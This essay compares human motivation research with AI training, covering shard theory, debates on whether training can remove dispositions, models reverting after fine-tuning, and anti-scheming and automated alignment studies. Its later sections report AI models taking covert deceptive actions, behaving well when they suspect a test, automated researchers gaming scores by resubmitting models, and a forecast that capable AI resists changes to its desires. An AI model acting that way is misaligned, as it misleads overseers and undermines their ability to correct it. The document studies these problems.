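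Simple value learning predicts that after payments stop, a student who was paid to do puzzles will do more of them than an unpaid student for a while, and then the same number. Suppose the fun of a puzzle is worth 5 and the payment 10, so the paid student comes to expect 15. On the first puzzle without payment, the prediction error is 5 − 15 = −10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the expected value falls to 10, then to 7.5, and approaches 5. If the student instead does fewer puzzles than an unpaid student, either the fun is now worth less than 5 or something outside the model, such as resentment or tiredness, is keeping the student away.

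### The dispute over the size of the effect

Judy Cameron and David Pierce argued in 1994 that rewards posed little danger to people's interest in a task. In a meta-analysis of 96 experiments, they found that rewards did not reduce interest overall and that praise increased it. Interest fell only when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing a task. Cameron and Pierce also found no loss of interest in five experiments that followed the same people through repeated sessions before, during and after reward.

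Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments. They separated what people did in a free period from how interested they said they were:

| Reward | Effect on free-choice behaviour (d) | Effect on reported interest (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Unexpected tangible reward | No significant effect | No significant effect |
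| Tangible reward for doing the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Tangible reward for completing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Tangible reward for doing it well | −0.28 | No significant effect |

An effect of −0.40 means that about 66% of unrewarded people would spend longer on the task than the average rewarded person. The effects on reported interest are less than half as large. People may judge their own interest poorly, or they may avoid a task that no longer pays while liking it nearly as much as before.

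Deci, Koestner and Ryan went further in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), calling the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. They objected, among other things, that it mixed dull tasks with interesting ones. People can't lose an interest they never had, so including dull tasks would hide the effect. Cameron and Pierce later separated the two kinds of task and found that rewards made people more willing to do dull ones. On interesting tasks, rewards did harm only when they were tangible, expected and loosely tied to how well people did. With Robert Eisenberger, they argued that rewarding people for meeting a clear standard shows them that they are competent and can make them feel freer.

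By then the two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Both accepted that praise usually helps and that promising people a prize for taking part in something enjoyable tends to make them do it less afterwards. They still disagreed about the effect of paying people for doing well, which is how many schools and employers use rewards. The measured effect depends partly on the comparison group, because people who are rewarded for good performance also learn that they did well. To isolate the effect of the money, an experimenter has to give the unpaid group the same feedback.

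### Brain scans and replications

Kou Murayama and colleagues looked for the effect in the brain in 2010. *Neural Correlates for Intrinsic Motivational Deficits of Schizophrenia* describes their task, in which 28 people either tried to stop a stopwatch themselves or pressed a button after it had stopped by itself. Trying to stop it was more interesting, and the cue for that version produced more activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward. Half the participants earned 200 yen each time they stopped the watch within a twentieth of a second of the five-second mark. When left alone afterwards, they played with the stopwatch less than the unpaid group did. In a second session without money, activity in their striatum no longer differed much between success and failure, while the unpaid group's still did.

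*To Reveal or Not to Reveal?* cites this and similar work as evidence that money eliminates intrinsic motivation. But disappointment could also have reduced the striatal response to success, even if participants enjoyed the game as much as before. They had learned that success brought 200 yen, and in the second session they received nothing for it.

Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014) scanned 64 people for a larger study, *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*, and did not find the drop. Money increased the brain's response to success while payments lasted, but the response did not fall below the unpaid group's after they stopped. After praise stopped, the response was higher than before. In Marsden, Ma and colleagues (2014), *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, people who chose to spend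 more free time on a task had weaker responses in several regions that help regulate thought and emotion, so a smaller brain response is not a reliable sign of less interest.

Most experiments measure interest within minutes or, as with the nursery-school children, within a couple of weeks. Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky (2017) tracked people's choices over many rounds after a temporary payment ended. Engagement fell at once, as Deci would have predicted, but soon returned to its original level or higher. The fall was smaller when the task was easier or the payment larger, which suggested to them that people wanted a break after working for money. If they are right, researchers who observe people only once, for eight minutes right after payment stops, can mistake a rest for a loss of interest. Wanting a break would not explain why some children drew less a week or more later.

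### Whether curiosity weakens

Curiosity is plausibly an innate drive. Ryan and his colleagues cite experiments from as early as 1930 in which animals endured pain or gave up food for a chance to explore. In *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, Di Domenico and Ryan (2017) define intrinsic motivation as a spontaneous tendency to be curious, seek challenges and practise skills. They connect it with brain systems for exploration and play that humans share with other animals.

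But interest in one puzzle is only a small part of curiosity. Deci's students had magazines in the room, and the children had a classroom full of toys. A student who put down the puzzle to read an article was still satisfying curiosity. The undermining experiments were not designed to test whether payment had weakened the drive itself. To show that, researchers would need to offer previously paid people new puzzles, unfamiliar places and questions that nobody had paid them to answer, and find that they explored all of these less.

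Deci's own theory also explains the loss of interest without a weaker drive. It treats autonomy and competence as universal needs, comparable to food and water. On this view, a student who has been paid for puzzles still needs autonomy as much as before, but the learned value of puzzles has changed because they no longer meet that need.

*Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment* describes an argument that money and interest act through the same dopamine circuits and can coexist, depending on whether people experience a reward as controlling or as something they endorse.

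### Why the two kinds of payment leave different things behind

Vouchers reward patients for acting against a motive, whereas Deci paid students to do something they already wanted to do. Few patients enjoy handing over a clean urine sample, so there is little enjoyment for payment to reduce. In this respect abstinence resembles the dull tasks in Cameron and Pierce's analysis, on which rewards did no harm.

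Abstinence can also bring rewards of its own. Suppose a day with cocaine is worth 10 to a patient and a day without it is worth 3. A voucher worth 9 raises the value of a day without cocaine to 12, so the patient abstains. If the patient finds a job and reconciles with a sister during the twelve weeks of vouchers, a day without cocaine may be worth 11 by the time they end. The patient then stays abstinent even though cocaine is still worth 10. If nothing else has improved, the value of a day without cocaine falls back to 3 and the patient probably relapses. A trial would include both kinds of patient, which would produce the sort of small average benefit that Ginley and her colleagues found. An hour's practice on a puzzle brings no comparable new rewards.

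Vouchers could still weaken any wish patients already have to quit. A patient who comes to believe they are abstaining only for the vouchers might start using again when the vouchers end. David Ledgerwood and Nancy Petry looked for this effect in 2006 and found no sign that contingency management reduced patients' motivation to change. The follow-up results also count against a large effect, which should have left treated patients worse off than others after the rewards ended.

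Differences in timing make direct comparison rough. Voucher programmes last for months and researchers check the results up to a year later, whereas in a typical undermining experiment they pay people once and test them the same day. For a fairer comparison, researchers would pay people for a hobby over twelve weeks and observe them for the next year. They would also ask former cocaine users, at the same intervals, to rate their craving in the places where they used to take the drug.

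## What human drives can and cannot show about AI training

Some AI researchers use people as evidence about AI systems. People start with a few crude drives and, after decades of experience, care about friendship, justice or a football team. If researchers understood how this happens, they might be able to use the rewards an AI system receives in training to predict what it will value. They might also learn whether later training could remove a motive the system already had.

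### Drives as a reward function

The comparison with AI training treats innate drives as a reward function, a lifetime of experience as training, and an adult's values as the result. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, takes this view in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, where he describes a reward function in the brain that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, among dozens of other terms. According to David Udell's *Shard Theory*, fixed circuits deep in the brain deliver reward and train the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

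This picture fits a program that learns a video game from its score, but it fits large language models, the systems behind chatbots, much less well because they learn first by predicting text and only later from rewards. Developers pretrain a model to predict each next word in an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model rates highly.

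In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes explains why pretraining has no close human counterpart. A pretrained model outputs the word it expects to come next. Someone listening to a friend also predicts the next word, but predicting it doesn't make the listener say it. People therefore imitate others when they want to, but a language model needs no such desire to imitate text. Byrnes thinks most of a model's tendencies come from pretraining.

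The working definition of "innate" excludes only tendencies learned from reward or punishment, so it would cover whatever a language model picks up in pretraining. But the model learns those tendencies from text that people wrote, which makes them more like a regional accent than like hunger.

The rewards that come later don't closely resemble drives either. Byrnes points out that human feedback captures what adults prefer, not the innate drives that helped produce those preferences. In his example, the innate drive behind laughter probably involves hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, while people who rate a chatbot's jokes apply an adult sense of humour.

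In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin examined whether AI systems should aim to satisfy human reward functions instead of people's desires or preferences. He found some reason to think this would help people live good lives, but said there was considerable uncertainty because psychologists have not settled how human motivation works. Collins later found evidence that memory and habit can explain choices usually attributed to reinforcement learning, which adds to that uncertainty.

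### Shard theory

In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that crude innate rewards are enough to build complicated values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke, so they come more easily the next time the friend is nearby. Pope and Turner use the term "shard" for an influence like this, which affects decisions only in certain contexts. According to AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, the theory focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

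Udell describes how the first shards might form:

1. A baby moves more or less at random until a lollipop reaches its tongue, and the sugar activates an innate reward circuit.
2. The circuit strengthens whatever the baby's brain was doing in the last 30 seconds or so that it had not been doing just before.
3. This includes a tendency to reach for bright red discs, so the baby reaches again when it next sees a lollipop.
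4. If crying brings a lollipop into view, the reward strengthens crying as well, and the two tendencies join into a longer chain.

The rule in the second step is even cruder than an eligibility trace, because it doesn't give more weight to the most recent events. The rule also strengthens accidental twitches, but these don't reliably lead to sugar, so later rewards rarely strengthen them further. The baby comes to want many things that have accompanied sugar, without necessarily wanting reward itself.

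The theory's more distinctive claim is that early values, once formed, could persist by controlling which rewards a person later encounters. Udell imagines a student who dislikes her own egotism and turns down a prestigious law school because she expects it to make her more egotistical. People also avoid heroin although they know it would be intensely rewarding. According to shard theory, their existing values lead them to avoid it because they foresee that the drug would create a desire strong enough to crowd those values out.

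The heroin example is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, since someone who cared only about long-term reward would also have reason to fear addiction, prison and an early death. The law student is a better example because money and status would keep rewarding her, but she is hypothetical. Aversion therapy suggests a limit to such self-control, since most patients who strongly wanted to lose their attraction to their own sex kept it. Apparently, people can more easily use their values to avoid acquiring a desire than to get rid of one.

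Udell acknowledges that the theory can't explain why people get better at credit assignment as they age. An adult can realise years later that an old decision was a mistake, even though no punishment arrives then and a crude reward circuit could not understand the reasoning. In 2022 he thought the theory was probably wrong but worth testing. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, also finds a gap, drawing on psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits research on conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences on learning, which may make values less dependent on context. The pirate game may be an example, because many players changed planets as soon as the researchers explained the rule, without any new losses.

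Another objection to shard theory, which explains people's values by their history of rewards, is that twin studies suggest differences in values are partly heritable. This objection is weaker if people inherit different reward functions, since two children could then learn different values from the same experiences.

### Learning that never stops

Byrnes defends this answer in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He believes that genes strongly influence personality and that parenting has little lasting effect on it, except in cases such as abuse and neglect. He also believes that people learn their goals from rewards during their lives. Byrnes argues that one belief leads to the other if learning continues into adulthood, although many readers think the two conflict.

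On his account, people keep moving towards whatever best satisfies their innate reward function in their current surroundings. A boy who learns to be quiet and tidy at home may discover at university that he enjoys noise and late nights. As his life changes, he tries many ways of living and keeps those that suit him. His parents' training fades because they no longer supply the rewards, while his reward function stays with him. A reader of the essay adds that genes could also act indirectly. For example, genes that make a child small and weak give the child more reason to learn to fear aggressive people, even with an ordinary reward function.

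Byrnes also argues that parents control little of the reward a child receives. He compares a parent's praise with the pleasure some children take in defiant thoughts. That pleasure rewards exactly those thoughts and might occur 3,000 times a day. Praise might come a few times a day, can reward a child who has misbehaved without being caught, and may be unwelcome. These numbers are illustrative, and Byrnes concedes that scientists don't know what innate reward could make defiance pleasant.

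His evidence for continued learning includes heritability research, which he cites partly from memory, and cultural changes such as the growing acceptance of gay marriage in the United States. Cultural change shows that adults can learn new attitudes, but not that they are moving towards what a fixed reward function favours. The Melbourne trial of sleep training, in which the groups no longer differed at age six, fits his account, but the result could also mean that nearly all children outgrow early sleep problems with or without training.

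Byrnes accepts some exceptions, such as childhood accents and some phobias, which often last for life. Renewal in Bouton's rats suggests a further qualification, that training which seems to have faded may survive and reappear in the right setting. Byrnes himself observes that people can have very different personalities with their family and friends.

He is closer to shard theory on whether an AI system would protect its desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes avoiding cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He expects highly capable AI systems to resist changes to their desires by default, since a system that wants to achieve something in the distant future is less likely to achieve it if it stops wanting it. But he considers this a strong tendency, not a certainty, because people often welcome changes in what they want.

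Byrnes also proposes that the brain itself stops some desires from changing. He suggests that innate detectors for faces, voices and touch teach a child what another person's suffering is like. This learning happens only while the detectors signal that someone is present. At other times the learned model still responds to thoughts of suffering, but its learning rate is zero, so no prediction error can change it. A man could then keep feeling bad about harming distant aliens, even if nobody would ever find out.

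An AI system whose rewards depend only on its visible behaviour has no such protection. If it breaks a rule to get what it wants and nobody notices, training rewards it for doing so. Byrnes's account of compassion is a hypothesis about brain circuits that nobody has fully mapped, but if it is right, human kindness depends on features that ordinary reward training would not reproduce.

### Changing a network directly

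Pope and Nora Belrose are much more optimistic about AI training. In their essay "AI is easy to control", which Byrnes quotes at length, they put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%. They argue that parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments. This works surprisingly well but unreliably, since children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. Developers, by contrast, can observe every part of an artificial network and calculate how to change it.

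They do this by gradient descent. After the model answers a training example, the developers' program computes its loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer was. For every parameter, the adjustable numbers that store what the model has learned, it calculates how a small increase would change the loss. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × (change in loss per unit increase in the parameter)

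A dopamine signal, by contrast, seems to carry roughly the same prediction error to many brain cells. Pope and Belrose, who write that "we are the innate reward system" of an AI, conclude that gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because the network could use the circuitry behind the plan to do better at its task.

Byrnes replies that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, through millions of other thoughts, and the brain need not erase it. He suspects this is because temporal-difference learning is much cruder than gradient descent. The human case therefore suggests that Pope and Belrose's claim about language models would fail for an AI that learned as a brain does, though it doesn't refute the claim for language models themselves. Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to learn that way, but acknowledges that other researchers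 reasonably disagree.

Gradient descent has its own limit, which can be seen in a model with two parameters, a and b. Suppose the output is a × x + b × t, where x is an ordinary input and t is 1 in some rare situation and 0 otherwise. If the loss is the square of the error, it changes at a rate of 2 × error × t as b increases. If the rare situation never occurs in training, t is always 0 and b stays the same however long training lasts. If b is 5, it adds 5 to the output the first time the situation arises. If developers include one example of the situation, with an error of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, one update on it lowers b from 5 to 4.

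Training can therefore be able to change every parameter and still not remove a disposition that its examples never bring out. Similarly, a mouse that always runs to its shelter never has the experiences that might weaken its urge to flee. But in a real network, most parameters serve many purposes, so training on other tasks would probably disturb an unused disposition as well. Pope and Belrose's argument depends on this disturbance being large enough to matter, which only experiments can establish.

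*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that having a model's parameters is far from understanding what they do, and that research on interpreting them has been slow. Gradient descent can lower a loss without this understanding, but developers would need it to confirm that training had removed a disposition rather than merely suppressed it.

Byrnes also disputes Pope and Belrose's view that parents and society shape most children into decent adults. He thinks innate social drives deserve most of the credit, and compares crediting parents to praising them for their child's four-chambered heart. If he is right, the success of human upbringing is poor evidence that rewards alone would make an AI decent, because the usual rewards for a language model contain no equivalent of those drives.

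### Language models that revert

Experiments can test part of this dispute by training a language model to behave in one way, training it again and measuring how much of the first behavior remains. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity.

Ji and colleagues base their explanation on the amount of data. Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, so the model fits the pretraining text more firmly. They derive that a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs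 joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, and the researchers name this assumption as the main weakness of their theory.

One set of experiments tested whether it is easier to undo fine-tuning than to continue it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three models, each on three datasets, and saved a copy of the model after each third of the data. They collected the copies' answers to new prompts, then trained an early copy on a later copy's answers (forward) and a later copy on an early copy's answers (back). These are the training losses for the first and last copies:

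| Fine-tuning data | Model | Back | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | Llama2-7B | 0.1666 | 0.2346 |
| Alpaca | Llama2-13B | 0.1835 | 0.2345 |
| Alpaca | Llama3-8B | 0.2341 | 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Llama2-7B | 0.2011 | 0.2542 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama2-13B | 0.1825 | 0.2429 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama3-8B | 0.2393 | 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | Llama2-7B | 0.2845 | 0.2883 |
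| BeaverTails | Llama2-13B | 0.2464 | 0.2606 |
| BeaverTails | Llama3-8B | 0.2277 | 0.2709 |

The loss was lower going back in all nine cases, and in all 18 comparisons between neighbouring copies. Some of those differences were tiny; the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the early copies' answers were more predictable and so easier for any model to learn. To rule that out, the researchers could have trained a separate model on both sets of answers and compared its losses.

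Another experiment came closer to testing relapse. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. They then trained the models on between 100 and 2,000 negative examples and used a separate program to judge the tone of their writing. They repeated the experiment with safe and unsafe answers to questions. Models that had received more positive or safe examples did better at first, but they quickly lost their advantage and ended up worse than the others. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model approaching its pretrained state. When they compared versions of one model with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of another model that had been pretrained on more text.

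The reversal is surprising because one would expect extra training in a behaviour to protect it. It happened only after Ji and colleagues had trained their models on the unwanted behaviour, whereas renewal takes only a change of place. This is more like reinstatement, in which a few new shocks revive an extinguished fear, although the models received examples of the behaviour itself. Ji and colleagues measured outputs and training losses, so their results show how easily behaviour reverted, but not what the models were disposed to do before the reverse training. The models are also small by current standards, and they did not follow any of them through all of pretraining and fine-tuning.

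*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples. It proposes that the examples that differ most from what the fine-tuned model would have predicted do the most to return it to its earlier behavior. If so, developers could protect safety training by leaving such examples out of later training, instead of adding more safety examples that a small amount of reverse training could undo.

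### Training models not to deceive

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to remove a tendency to scheme from models already in use. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, meaning ones that conflict with what people intended. Because scheming is hard to observe, the researchers measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Several leading models of the time took such actions, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

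In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes how researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read a general set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. The researchers started from the public versions, which had already gone through extensive safety training. In the scenarios, the model had to carry out tasks by taking actions. Sometimes its instructions included a goal that might motivate deception, and sometimes any such goal had to come from the model itself.

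*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that deliberative alignment training reduced o3's rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations from 13.0% to 0.4%, a drop of about 97%. If the rate were the same outside the tests, the model would still act covertly about 40 times in 10,000 similar actions.

The drop in deception may not reflect a weaker tendency to deceive, because the models could sometimes tell that they were being tested. Apollo Research reports that their growing ability to do this complicates the results. A model that had learned to behave well whenever it suspected a test would show the same drop as one that no longer tended to deceive. Clinicians who used aversion therapy faced a similar difficulty when patients such as Janice learned to tell them what they wanted to hear. The study gives strong evidence that training changed behaviour in the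 scenarios, but much weaker evidence about the disposition behind that behaviour.

### Automated training against ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study, tested whether AI systems can find ways to correct other AI systems. It covered ten failures, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and power seeking. For each failure, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, applying each to a small open model for about 30 minutes, and reading one another's results. They could not use a stronger model's answers as training material.

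The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method had closed half of the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. With two tests, a method that closed 0.8 of the gap on one and 0.2 on the other would get √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A method that made no progress on one of the tests would get 0, however well it did on the rest.

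Chen and colleagues found that, for all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods selected for additional checks also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case. But when the automated researchers worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Varied training seems to produce a broader change, much as extinction in several places might make a rat's response less dependent on one chamber.

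The failures did not disappear. In several runs on flattery, done to test which parts of the system mattered, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. About 74% of the proposed methods trained the model on material it had generated itself. This suggests that the small models could often produce acceptable answers before training, and that training made them do so more reliably. In the terms used for people and animals, this looks more like a change in policy than the creation or removal of a motive.

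The automated researchers could also raise their scores without improving the model, much as people rewarded for lower pain ratings could choose lower numbers. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the automated researcher resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods the study reported as successful came from a cheating attempt.

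In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours, the best result, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a behavioural audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise when it was being tested, which addresses part of the problem in the anti-scheming study.

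These measurements all concern behaviour. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company would often want to do next. Ji's results give a reason to expect some loss, but Ji trained models on the opposite of the desired behaviour, and ordinary tasks might do less damage.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Several differences between people and AI systems limit what evidence about one can show about the other.

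Developers can rewrite an AI system's reward function before the next round of training. Nobody can do this for a person's hunger, although drugs can temporarily change a drive, as they did when rats suddenly wanted salt. A human drive may therefore survive years of punishment, but this does not show that an AI system would keep a goal after its developers changed what they reward. Successful retraining of an AI system also gives no reason to think that people could unlearn hunger.

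A new reward function changes a model only through further training, and most language models don't use a reward function after deployment. A person who has learned to ignore hunger still has the drive that makes food rewarding, whereas a deployed language model has only what training left in its parameters.

**Which parameters an update reaches.** The brain's reward signals cannot be directed at one unwanted desire, while researchers can calculate a separate change for each parameter of a network. They can also edit a network directly, without using rewards. Some methods in Chen's study aimed to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably by altering a pattern of internal activity that controls refusal. The closest parallel in animals is silencing the cells that kept trained mice from fleeing a looming disc. Such methods can reveal a response that still exists but no longer shows in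 behaviour. Clinicians have no equally precise way to target a patient's craving or attraction.

Going without food makes an animal hungrier, but a language model has no internal state, like blood sugar, that falls over time. Its parameters stay the same between conversations, so time alone cannot produce the spontaneous recovery that Pavlov saw. A change of context can still bring back a suppressed response, because a new prompt may resemble situations that the safety training never covered. Human evidence about hunger would be more relevant to an AI agent with an internal state that runs down, like the one Laurencon and colleagues built.

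**Whether researchers can copy and retest the learner.** Testing a person's fear can also change it, since someone who climbs a tower to test a fear of heights gets another session of exposure. Researchers can test a copy of a language model, discard it and start again from the original. They can also treat one copy and leave another untouched, which removes the individual differences that complicate most of the studies of people. Byrnes warns that this advantage would shrink for a system that keeps learning while in use, because it would change as it read new material. Researchers could let test copies keep learning too, but they could not anticipate everything the real system would encounter.

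Because models can be copied, researchers could test self-preservation far more thoroughly in a model than in an animal. The ten failures in Chen's study did not include self-preservation; the closest was power seeking, which is different. Researchers could take a model that tends to avoid being shut down, train it until the tendency no longer appears, and compare it with a similar model that had never shown the tendency. They would give both models small numbers of examples of avoiding shutdown and count how many each needed before it avoided shutdown in new situations. If the retrained model needed far fewer, some of the old disposition had probably survived. If both needed about the same number, and the retrained model also behaved well in unfamiliar settings and after long training on other tasks, that would be much better evidence of removal than a low score on the original test.
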